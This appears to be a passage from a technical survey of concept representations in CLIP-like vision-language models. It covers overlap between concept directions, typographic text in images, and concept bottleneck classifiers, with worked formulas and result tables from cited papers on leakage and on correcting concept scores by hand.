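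On SugarCrepe's attribute swaps, a SigLIP model fine-tuned in the usual way scored 74.2 per cent. C²LIP, trained on the same data, scored 78.5 per cent with the short phrases alone and 78.8 per cent with the patch selection as well. Nearly all the gain came from the phrases, which supports the explanation based on captions and the training loss more than the one based on merging. ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.9 to 73.5 per cent, a smaller drop than NegCLIP's. C²LIP still got about a third of the attribute swaps in SugarCrepe++ wrong.

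## Why a direction with one name can carry several concepts

Binding only matters when a scene contains several objects. Even a photograph of one man can be misread, because the vector for "necktie" may also respond to his beard. Such overlaps occur because some concepts often appear together, some are related in meaning, there are more concepts than dimensions, and CLIP treats a written word much like the thing it names. Simple algebra can remove some of the overlap, but only if you know which other concept is interfering.

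### What overlap does to a score

Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be vectors of length one for "beard" and "necktie", with a cosine similarity of $\rho$. If an image contains an amount $c_A$ of the first concept and $c_B$ of the second, its dot products with the two vectors are

$$s_A = c_A + \rho\, c_B, \qquad s_B = c_B + \rho\, c_A$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, a bearded man without a tie ($c_A = 1$, $c_B = 0$) scores 0.5 for "necktie". A clean-shaven man whose tie is half hidden ($c_A = 0$, $c_B = 0.5$) also scores 0.5, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the two photographs.

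Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, call the unwanted term a ghost signal. They study heat maps that mark the parts of a picture that match a word. These maps often highlight a dog when the word is "cat". To see how common overlap is, they compared the text embeddings of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average cosine similarity was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10, so no two classes were perpendicular.

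The average of 0.59 measures an offset that all the class names share, because the average cosine similarity of a large set of unit-length vectors is almost exactly the squared length of their mean. Mean-centring removes this offset, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies it to its image and concept vectors before comparing them. The overlap that matters is what remains between particular pairs, such as two breeds of terrier.

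Bilgiç and colleagues also checked whether overlap predicts false highlighting. Across five ways of making heat maps, the correlation between a pair's cosine similarity and how much the absent class was highlighted was between 0.18 and 0.35. Overlap therefore accounts for only 3 to 12 per cent of the variation, too little to support the paper's claim that overlap directly controls false highlighting. The rest of the absent class's vector also responds to the image, and this response can outweigh or cancel the ghost signal.

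### Concepts that appear together

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated directions for the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA, using two ordinary image classifiers instead of CLIP. Attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones, had similar directions, while "moustache" and "makeup" had opposite ones. Using the "necktie" direction to edit a face in an image generator could also add a moustache.

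Some of this overlap may come from the way they estimated the directions. Their starting method amounts to subtracting the average embedding of images without the concept from the average of those with it. Suppose a network represents "necktie" and "beard" with perpendicular vectors $n$ and $b$, each of length one. Half the faces have a tie and half have a beard, but 75 per cent of the faces with a tie have a beard, compared with 25 per cent of those without. The estimated directions are then

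$$n + 0.5\,b \quad\text{for "necktie"}, \qquad b + 0.5\,n \quad\text{for "beard"}$$

The two estimated directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although the network keeps the two concepts completely separate. The cosine similarity therefore depends on the sample of images as well as on the encoder. Here, a sample with equal numbers of images showing both concepts, only the first, only the second, and neither would give the correct cosine similarity.

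Probes can have the same fault and still be accurate. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a ResNet50, another ordinary image classifier. For each object, they collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly labelled as containing it. They then trained a second probe to detect the object, using only these mistakes as positive examples. On new images, the second probes were right 74 per cent of the time on average, compared with 81 per cent for the original probes and 50 per cent for guessing. The two probes for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

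High accuracy doesn't prove that a probe has learned the right concept. But the experiment doesn't establish Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' suggestion that the normal probes relied mostly on fields and fences. Even a probe with exactly the right direction has some false positives, and these all lie far along that direction, so a second probe trained on them would partly learn the same direction.

A better test uses images in which an object's usual context is missing or reversed. Waterbirds does this for CLIP by changing the background. Zhao and colleagues removed background directions and recovered only part of the lost accuracy. *From What to How* (2025) searched ImageNet more widely and found over 220 cases in which something other than the object produced a confident wrong answer. The causes included ambiguous names, compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", written text and misleading visual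 context. Linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings did worse than comparison with class names when the visual context was misleading, but better with ambiguous names and written text. This makes sense because a trained classifier learns whatever accompanies a class in its training photographs, while a text vector includes everything the name can mean.

### Familiar and unfamiliar company

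The captions CLIP learned from also affect how it recognises objects. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often words share a caption in LAION-400M. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares this frequency with what chance would produce:

$$\text{pmi}(a,b) = \log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

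Say "broom" appears in one caption in 10,000 and "floor" in one in 100. By chance, both would appear in one caption in a million. If both actually appear in 20 in a million, the score is $\log 20$, or about 3. Dividing by the separate frequencies matters because CLIP is known to recognise common things better than rare ones.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the object. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5 per cent of pairs with the highest scores than for the 5 per cent with the lowest. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.97, presumably using average accuracy over groups of images, since a single answer can only be right or wrong. The gap was only slightly smaller for the largest model (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8).

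An image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, although Qu and Xie found its pictures realistic. Their second experiment avoids most of this problem by using real ImageNet photographs, with a small picture of another object pasted at a random position. They still found a gap of 10 points, probably because objects that rarely appear with the right class often appear with a wrong one. For example, an anchor pasted onto a photograph of a broom would raise the score for "ship". Fine-tuning on photographs with pasted objects cut the gap to 1 point on new photographs of the same kind, but made little difference on the generated images.

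In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion, that CLIP learns to disentangle objects. They selected images whose combinations of objects never occurred in the training data, and found that the frequencies of the individual objects accurately predicted CLIP's performance. However, because all the combinations were new, co-occurrence could hardly vary, so the test could hardly detect its effect. CLIP may well recognise objects in new combinations, but less reliably than in familiar ones.

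Concepts that occur together don't need to have similar directions. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (2025) learned a dictionary of vectors for CLIP embeddings, with one group of vectors for each labelled concept. Vectors in the same group were often active together, yet their average cosine similarity was −0.06. The training encourages this, because two vectors used together can reconstruct more of an image's embedding if they point in different directions.

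### Overlap that reflects meaning

Some overlap between concept vectors is correct, so entanglement is not always a flaw. A poodle is a dog, so an image of a poodle should score highly for "dog". If the vectors for "poodle" and "dog" were perpendicular, the embedding would be worse for search.

This defence doesn't cover every pair of concepts. Antonyms in CLIP still overlapped slightly after centring, although a photograph seldom shows both night and day. *CRCE* (2025), a paper on removing concepts from image generators, also cites research in which CLIP's similarities didn't match people's judgements. Even a relation that holds in general may not hold in a given picture. Beards and neckties may both be common in formal portraits of men, but a beard is poor evidence that a particular man is wearing a tie.

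*CHOQOLATE* (2026) groups concepts whose CLIP scores rise together and presents each group as a word cloud. This avoids showing the reader a precise name that the score can't support. But if "beard" and "necktie" end up in one group, the reader can't tell from the group which of the two mattered.

### More concepts than dimensions

An embedding of 512 numbers can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If CLIP uses the nearly perpendicular ones, as the sparse version of the linear representation hypothesis suggests, every pair of directions interferes slightly.

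A rough calculation shows how small overlaps between concept directions add up. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative. If an image contains 20 concepts with a weight of 1 each, an unrelated concept will typically score about 0.2 in either direction. Among 15,000 words, the highest-scoring absent one would reach about 0.8. The concepts that are present would score 1, give or take 0.2, so a ranking by dot product would place some absent concepts above some present ones.

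A sparse code can do better because it fits all the concepts together and can reject a word whose score the others already explain. For random directions, a standard estimate is that minimising the total weight recovers $k$ concepts out of $n$ exactly if the embedding has more than about $2k\ln(n/k)$ numbers. With 512 numbers and 15,000 words, the limit is about 40 concepts per image. The practical limit must be lower because real vocabularies contain many related words and CLIP's embeddings are only partly sums of concept directions.

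### Words in the picture

A handwritten label on an object can make CLIP classify the object as whatever is written on the label. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, recounts that Goh and colleagues described this in 2021. The vector for "dog" therefore responds to both a dog and the written word. This is useful when someone searches for a poster by its text, but not when a system has to identify an object.

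The problem persists in later models. *Not What You Asked For* cites SCAM, a benchmark of real photographs with added text, which lowered the accuracy of 99 vision–language models by an average of 26 per cent. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) found that written text also misleads newer systems that use CLIP's image encoder to answer questions about pictures.

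Researchers have traced the effect to particular attention heads, components in the later layers of the image encoder that pass information about text to the final embedding. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found such heads without labelled data and suppressed them. Across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, this improved classification of objects with written labels by 46.9 per cent in the best case and reduced accuracy on general images by up to 1 per cent.

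*Dyslexify* (2025) lists fine-tuning, SAEs and a learned projection of the embedding among earlier remedies. According to *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025), a linear projection can partly separate written text from visual content. The word and the object therefore can't have exactly the same direction, or no projection could separate them. An organisation that has kept only the embeddings can still apply a projection, but it would need the original images to suppress attention heads.

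### Fur or the whole dog

A feature named "dog" might respond to a whole dog or only to fur. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) describe this as a difference in information scope, meaning how much of the image a feature draws on. They trained SAEs on the patch vectors inside three CLIP image encoders, so their results apply only indirectly to the final embedding.

To measure scope, they cropped each image twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch. Most of the picture is identical in both crops, but its position and surroundings differ slightly. They then mapped where a feature was active in the shared area and calculated how far the activation had moved:

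$$\text{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\frac{\text{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\,M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)}{D}$$

Here $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the two activation maps of feature $j$ for image $m$, each scaled to add up to 1. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the least average distance the activation must travel to turn one map into the other, and $D$ is the diagonal of the shared area. In the smallest model, $D$ is about 18 patches, so a feature whose activation moves five patches scores 0.27. Ro and colleagues classed features in that model as global if they scored above 0.14 and as local otherwise. By this rule, 7,247 of 24,576 features were global.

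They removed each group in turn and trained linear probes on what was left. This is the accuracy on ImageNet:

| CLIP model | All features | Global removed | Local removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 74.8% | 75.5% | 64.9% |
| L/14 | 80.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| L/14, higher resolution | 80.7% | 82.1% | 82.9% |

Local features were more important for labelling every pixel of a scene. Removing them cut the B/16 model's score on this task from 25.9 to 11.7. The classification results are harder to interpret because removing either group of features improved the last model's performance.

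The score also can't distinguish a feature that responds to fur from one that responds to the whole dog. The whole-dog feature could stay in place when the crop shifts, as the fur feature would, so both would count as local. To tell them apart, someone would have to test the model on images of fur without a dog and of a dog without visible fur.

### Whether three is three

Number is a good test of whether a direction carries only the concept it is named for, since three dots and three raised fingers have little in common besides number. For each kind of picture, Sonthalia and colleagues paired each image of two with a similar image of three, averaged the differences between their embeddings to get a direction, and tested it on other pairs, including pairs from the other kinds. Their control used pairs drawn at random from all the number images. In CLIP, the direction from each kind of picture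 beat this control on every other kind, but the average cosine similarities were only 0.08 to 0.29.

Those figures understate the agreement, because two photographs differ in many ways besides number. Even within one kind of picture, a pair's difference had an average cosine similarity of only 0.51 to 0.74 with the direction. Dividing each figure for transfer by the figure within the kind of picture tested removes most of this noise and gives an estimate of the similarity between the directions themselves:

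| Kinds of picture | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| dots and spheres | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| fingers and written digits | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| fingers and spheres | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| dots and written digits | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| spheres and written digits | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| dots and fingers | 0.15 | 0.32 |

Each pair gives two estimates, one for transfer each way, and they agree to within about 0.02. If each direction consists of a shared part and an unrelated part specific to the kind of picture, each estimate is roughly the fraction of squared length that comes from the shared part. On that assumption, CLIP's "two to three" direction for fingers shares about a third of its squared length with the one for digits, and the rest is specific to pictures of fingers.

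Even the shared part may not represent only number. Dots and spheres may agree best because a third dot or sphere also fills more of the picture. Fingers and written digits give stronger evidence of a shared number concept, because a written 3 doesn't contain three of anything. CLIP seems to represent number partly independently of what is being counted. In a classifier trained only on labels, 8 of the 12 transfers between kinds of picture were no better than the control.

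Other concepts transferred at widely varying rates. Across all 46 encoders, the change from dog to horse transferred detectably between styles such as photographs and sketches in 99 per cent of tests, and the change from young to old transferred between faces and hands in 95 per cent. The change from dry to wet transferred in only 18 per cent.

### When algebra can separate them

For two concepts with known vectors, the equations for the scores have the solution

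$$c_B = \frac{s_B - \rho\, s_A}{1-\rho^2}$$

Projecting an image's embedding onto the part of "necktie" perpendicular to "beard" gives the same result, up to a constant. With $\rho = 0.5$, a beard without a tie then scores 0 and a tie without a beard scores 0.87, so projection works when the overlap is moderate. It fails for near-synonyms because with $\rho = 0.95$ the tie without a beard scores only 0.31, while random variation in the embedding is as large as before.

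Bilgiç and colleagues use this idea to clean up heat maps, removing several distracting concepts from a word's vector at once. They scored how well a heat map picked out the right object and stayed dark for an absent one. Guessing would score 50. With distractors chosen by a language model, the average rose from 70.7 to 75.5. The gain for CLIP ranged from 1 to 15 points depending on the type of heat map. With ImageNet class names as distractors, one type fell from 79.6 to 77.5. In a study with 200 people, the corrected maps made it easier to tell which class a map was for. CLIP still classifies images using the uncorrected vectors.

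Projection also removes overlap that should remain. If someone projects "poodle" out of "dog", an image that matches the "poodle" vector exactly scores 0 for "dog". Bilgiç and colleagues leave out distractors that are very similar to the target, which reduces this problem, but someone has to choose the similarity cut-off.

It can go wrong even for unrelated concepts if the vectors themselves are impure. In the earlier example, the estimated directions were $n + 0.5\,b$ and $b + 0.5\,n$. Removing the second from the first leaves a multiple of $n - 0.5\,b$, so a beard now counts as evidence against a tie. Erogullari and colleagues instead adjust all the directions together. They add a penalty to the training loss,

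$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2$$

where the rows of $C$ are the concept directions, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This can recover $n$ and $b$ in the example. On CelebA and on artificial birds with deliberately correlated beaks and tails, it made the directions almost perpendicular with little loss in detecting the concepts. If $\alpha$ is too large, the directions become perpendicular but meaningless.

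Erasing one concept can change others, even when the edit is designed to leave them alone. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) found small but consistent changes of this kind in an image generator. It attributes them to the text encoder, which mixes information from neighbouring words into each word's vector, so the vector for "church" in a prompt isn't exactly the one used to design the edit.

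*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, using a learned projection from CLIP's embedding to named concepts. For photographs of indigo buntings, the concept "a blue-gray body" pointed to the bird 96.7 per cent of the time, while "a red face" hardly matched it. But a general bird detector would also point to the bird. A harder test would compare "a blue-gray body" with "a brown body" on the same photographs, because both concepts describe the same part of the bird and differ only in colour.

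## Classifiers that decide from concept scores

A word list or a sparse code describes an embedding, but a classifier that uses the embedding may depend on something the description leaves out. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids this by computing a score for each of a set of named concepts and deciding from those scores alone. Each decision is a sum of contributions from named concepts, and a person who spots a wrong score can replace it and see how the decision changes.

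Some of these classifiers are now nearly as accurate as ordinary ones. Their weakness is leakage, where the classifier uses information in a score beyond the concept the score is named for. With enough scores, the classifier still works even if the names are nonsense.

### From scores to a decision

To build such a classifier on CLIP, someone first lists the concepts or asks a language model for them. CLIP embeds each concept's name as a text vector $t_k$, and the dot product with an image's embedding $x$ gives a raw score. These scores differ little from one image to another. In an example on small photographs, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) gives an average of 15 for 100 times the cosine similarity, with nine in ten scores between 11 and 19. It therefore helps to subtract each concept's mean $\mu_k$ over the training images and divide by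 its standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

$$s_k = \frac{100\,x\cdot t_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad z_y = b_y + \sum_k v_{yk}\,s_k$$

The second equation is the final layer, which computes a total $z_y$ for class $y$. Training fits the weights $v_{yk}$ to labelled images, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

Suppose a classifier uses four concepts to tell lemons from oranges. Each concept's weight is its weight for "lemon" minus its weight for "orange", so a positive total means "lemon". The photograph shows a lemon in an orange bowl.

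| Concept | Raw score | Mean | Standard deviation | $s_k$ | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow skin | 17 | 15 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| orange skin | 20 | 15 | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| oval shape | 15 | 14 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| green leaves | 14 | 16 | 2 | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The contributions add up to −0.6, so the classifier predicts "orange" with a probability of 0.65. The score for "orange skin" outweighs everything else in the table, presumably because of the bowl.

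Someone who looks at the photograph can correct that score, but has to decide which number means "absent". Zero is the wrong choice because it stands for an average image. If training photographs without orange skin average −0.5, the person can use that value instead. The corrected contribution is then +0.45 and the total is 1.65, which changes the answer to "lemon" with a probability of 0.84.

In this example the correction works as intended. However, the classifier learned its weight of −0.9 from CLIP's scores, which may also have responded to things other than the skin, while the number typed in by hand reflects only the person's judgement about the skin.

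### Where the concepts and scores come from

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the best-known design, the label-free CBM, in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). They asked the language model GPT-3 for the important features of each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They then removed long phrases, near-copies of class names, near-duplicates, and concepts that matched hardly any training images. This left 4,505 concepts for ImageNet. Asking what is often seen around a class deliberately brings in context, so a duck classifier could rely on "water", and an explanation citing water would be correct.

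The label-free CBM can use any image encoder. For each concept, it learns one direction in the encoder's embedding space, so that scores along that direction rise and fall across the training images with CLIP's scores for the concept. It drops concepts whose scores match CLIP's poorly. The final layer keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

Language in a Bottle (LaBo) also gets candidate concepts from a language model and selects a subset, but it is simpler because it feeds CLIP's similarity scores directly into the final layer. DN-CBM takes its concepts from the units of a sparse autoencoder and names each by the nearest text embedding, so nobody can specify the list in advance.

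In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) used an object detector instead of CLIP to determine which concepts appear in a picture. They objected that earlier models gave high scores to concepts missing from the picture and used some that no picture can show, such as "loud music". They used the detector to draw a box around each candidate concept, discarded concepts it never found, and trained the concept scores on the resulting yes-or-no labels.

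### Accuracy against a plain probe

Oikarinen and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary final layer on the same embeddings, and with one made as sparse as their model. The two CIFAR rows use CLIP's image encoder, and the others use encoders trained on labelled images.

| Dataset | Ordinary layer | Sparse ordinary layer | Label-free CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
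| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 58.3% | 65.1% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 76.7% | 76.0% | 74.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 48.6% | 38.5% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.4% | 72.0% |

On CIFAR-100, a classifier using about 30 concept scores per class scored nearly seven points higher than one using about 30 raw coordinates. This suggests the concept directions are useful, although the proper comparison would be an equally sparse layer on random words.

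The gap has since narrowed on easier datasets. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested four image encoders on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The best bottleneck on each encoder came within 0.4 to 1.2 points of a linear probe. In the highest-scoring pair, the bottleneck reached 96.1 per cent and the probe 96.6. On Places365, with an older encoder, the paper's own bottleneck reached only 35.4 per cent and the probe 47.3. On the full ImageNet, the paper reports 81.6 per cent for its own model and quotes 84.0 for LaBo, but the two use different encoders, so the scores are weak evidence of which bottleneck is better.

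### Why enough scores recover the embedding

These accuracies are not good evidence that a classifier decides from concepts, because counting dimensions shows that it could reach them without using what the concept names mean.

Put the $k$ concept vectors into the rows of a matrix $T$, so that the scores are $s = Tx$. (Standardising only rescales and shifts them, which the final layer can undo.) A final layer with weights $v$ then computes

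$$v\cdot s = v\cdot(Tx) = (T^\top v)\cdot x$$

This is a linear probe on the embedding with weights $T^\top v$. The layer copies a given probe with weights $w$ if $T^\top v = w$, which is $d$ equations in $k$ unknowns, where $d$ is the length of the embedding. If the concept vectors span the whole space, a solution exists for every $w$. For a 512-number CLIP embedding, 512 concepts are enough, as long as none of their vectors is a weighted sum of the others.

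Two dimensions are enough to see this at work. Suppose a probe recognises dogs by the first coordinate alone, so $w = (1, 0)$. Suppose also that the only two "concepts" are the Latin legal terms "usufruct" at (0.6, 0.8) and "stipulatio" at (0.8, −0.6). Then

$$0.6\,s_{\text{usufruct}} + 0.8\,s_{\text{stipulatio}} = x_1$$

The bottleneck recognises dogs exactly as well as the probe, and it explains each dog as a mixture of two Roman legal institutions.

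Fewer concepts than dimensions still preserve a lot. Srivastava and colleagues prove that if the $k$ concept directions are random, the average squared error in copying a probe is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{for } k<d$$

and zero from $k = d$ onwards, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the embeddings along their most variable direction. The bound falls in a straight line, so 256 random directions out of 512 already halve it.

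Leakage can also occur with very few concepts if the scores are graded. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 may both mean "present", while the difference between them carries other information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a test on handwritten digits in which a model had only two active concepts and still did much better than chance at the final task.

### Random words in place of concepts

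Tapli and colleagues tested this implication of the algebra by replacing the concepts for ImageNet100 with terms from an encyclopedia article on Roman law, and with random strings such as "yeoxs". Bottlenecks with two linear layers still scored over 85 per cent, and swapping relevant concepts for random strings made almost no difference.

To fix this, Tapli and colleagues make the step from image to concept scores non-linear, so that the two layers can't merge into one. Replacing the concepts with random strings then lowers accuracy by about 25 points, which they take as a sign that accuracy now reflects the relevance of the concepts. It does so only partly, because the model scored 85.5 per cent with relevant concepts and so must still have scored about 60 per cent with 2,500 random strings, in a task where guessing scores 1 per cent. The model learns to predict how similar each image is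 to each string, and those similarities still depend on what the image shows. The fix also doesn't apply to designs such as LaBo, whose scores are CLIP's own dot products.

They also propose checking a concept list before training. For each image, they standardise the scores, keep the 100 highest, turn them into probabilities with a softmax, and compute the entropy. Low entropy means that a few concepts stand out, and the maximum is $\ln 100$, or about 4.61.

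| Concept list | ImageNet100 | Places365 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 3.08 | 4.31 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.51 | 4.49 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.57 | 4.55 |

For everyday objects and scenes, relevant concepts clearly differ from nonsense. For birds, the relevant concepts are attributes that people annotated, such as the shape of the bill, and their value is only slightly lower than that of Roman law. The scores here come from SAIL, another model that matches images with text. They suggest that SAIL barely distinguishes the attributes a particular bird has from those it lacks.

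### Limiting the concepts per decision

If many concept scores together can rebuild the embedding, using only a few should prevent this. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class, and compare models at the same NEC.

A limit of 30 may be too loose when the list is long, because training can pick the 30 most useful directions. By a rough calculation like the earlier one for random words, the best 30 of 4,505 random directions in 512 dimensions can combine into weights with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to any probe's weights. The best five reach only about 0.4.

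With five concepts per class, VLG-CBM beat earlier methods by 4 to 51 points on five datasets. Averaged over a range of limits on concepts per class, its lead was 0.5 to 30 points. Leakage would make the lead shrink as the limit rises, because extra concepts help a model with poor scores recover the embedding.

But VLG-CBM has its own leak, which *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) traces to how the detector labels the training images. For a photograph of a robin, the detector looks only for concepts that the language model listed for robins. If "red breast" appears on no other bird's list, no other bird can get that label, even if its breast is red. The score for "red breast" is then trained to indicate robins, and a classifier needs only one such concept to identify the species. Good accuracy with five concepts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

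### Comparing the scores with human labels

A more direct check compares the concept scores with human annotations. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) gave each design the same concepts that human annotators had used. When CLIP labelled the images, its precision and recall averaged 0.58 and 0.65 on CelebA, 0.53 and 0.58 on CUB, and about 0.3 on computer-generated scenes of simple coloured shapes. The detector did much better on CUB, with 0.97 and 0.90, but worse on the shapes, where its precision was 0.18.

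They then trained classifiers to predict the gender recorded for each celebrity from 39 other attributes, and the species of each bird from 112.

| Model | CelebA: final answer | CelebA: concepts | CelebA: leakage | CUB: final answer | CUB: concepts | CUB: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
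| Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

On CelebA, the models that scored worst on concepts gave the best final answers. Debole and colleagues describe the concept measure as the area under the ROC curve, on which guessing scores 0.5. Averages of 0.25 would then mean that many concept scores tend to be higher when the concept is absent. The paper may therefore have used a different scale, so only the ranking of the models is safe to use.

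For the leakage column, they ordered the concepts from least to most correlated with the final answer. They trained one classifier on the human labels of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. They repeated this for every length of the list and averaged how much better the second classifier did. If scores for "blurry" help predict gender when the human labels don't, those scores contain information about something other than blur. VLG-CBM's leakage of 0.92 on CelebA is close to the maximum of 1.

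The low leakage on CUB is limited reassurance, because it may result from how the photographs are labelled. Researchers usually give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, and those labels together identify the species. If Debole and colleagues used these human labels, the classifier trained on them soon becomes almost perfect, and no model's scores can beat it by much.

LaBo's result also fits the dimension count. Its published accuracy on CUB is 81.0 per cent with thousands of concepts, while here it scored 0.27 with 112. Debole and colleagues attribute the low score to the lack of an encoder trained on birds, but the published result also came from CLIP scores, so the shorter list of concepts probably contributed.

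### How much the bird labels can explain

CUB is the standard test for these models. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how well the species can be identified from the concepts alone. They trained classifiers on the concept labels that annotators gave to individual photographs. The best classifier was right 37.5 per cent of the time, about half as often as typical concept bottlenecks.

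A classifier could exceed this figure, because only one annotator labelled each photograph, and an image may show how curved a beak is when the label only records that it is curved. The label-free CBM's 74.3 per cent also comes from a different list of concepts. Still, the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

Part of it comes from giving every bird of a species the same labels, which match the annotators' labels for individual photographs only 82 per cent of the time. If a model's concept scores match the species-wide labels more often than that, it must be recognising the species, because it is scoring leg colours that the photograph doesn't show.

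Saralajew and colleagues tested this by limiting how much of the image each concept score could depend on, then fitting a linear probe to the scores. The encoders were ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP.

| Area behind each score | Concepts correct | Species correct, from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
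| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

When the largest patches replaced the whole image, concept accuracy fell by five points and species accuracy fell by 29. Most of the species information in the scores therefore came from outside any single patch. Some of this drop is to be expected, because a small patch can't show the shape of a wing. Concept scores from CLIP's final embedding also use the whole image, as in the first row.

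Even with small patches, a score could rely on the wrong part of the bird. With species-wide labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80 per cent of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18 per cent of the time. The head identifies the species best, so scores for wing and tail concepts relied on it too.

They also tested a concept embedding model (CEM), a popular variant that gives each concept a vector as well as a score. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted species still changed in 19 per cent of cases, and anyone monitoring the scores would have missed the reason.

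### Correcting scores by hand

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for testing corrections under controlled conditions. It contains drawings of two made-up types of robot, and a known rule determines the type from features such as the shape of the head and feet. An ordinary neural network classified 88 per cent of the drawings correctly. The table shows the accuracy of a CBM before and after they replaced its most influential uncertain scores with the true values.

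| Concepts | No correction | Up to one | Up to three | All uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Those annotators would list from a sample | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with CLIP labelling the images | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

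With the right concepts and human-quality labels, correcting at most one score cut the number of errors by nearly half and made the CBM more accurate than the ordinary network. Further corrections hardly helped. The sample in the second row lacked some types of foot, and correcting scores can't add a concept that isn't on the list. Even with the scores for every listed concept corrected, the model correctly classified only 77 per cent of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92 per cent of the rest.

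The last three rows use the label-free CBM, and there every true value lowered accuracy. With CLIP's labels, correcting every score turned at least a quarter of the right answers into wrong ones. The cause could have been CLIP's poor labels, since these drawings are unlike ordinary photographs. To test this, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounding its scores to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change whether the model judges a concept to be present, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The classifiers relied on the exact values of the scores, and any correction destroys that information. The same drop appeared on two real datasets.

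Training the final layer on rounded scores from the start would avoid the mismatch, but it lowers accuracy somewhat. Saralajew and colleagues also point out that it doesn't stop leakage when every example in a class has the same concept labels, because a list of zeros and ones can still identify the class.

The gain from corrections also depends on the reviewer. A simulated expert who was right 80 per cent of the time about every concept achieved 42 per cent of the gain from perfect corrections on the first two lists. A language model with about the same overall accuracy achieved only 11 per cent, because its mistakes were concentrated on whether a robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. A reviewer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be.

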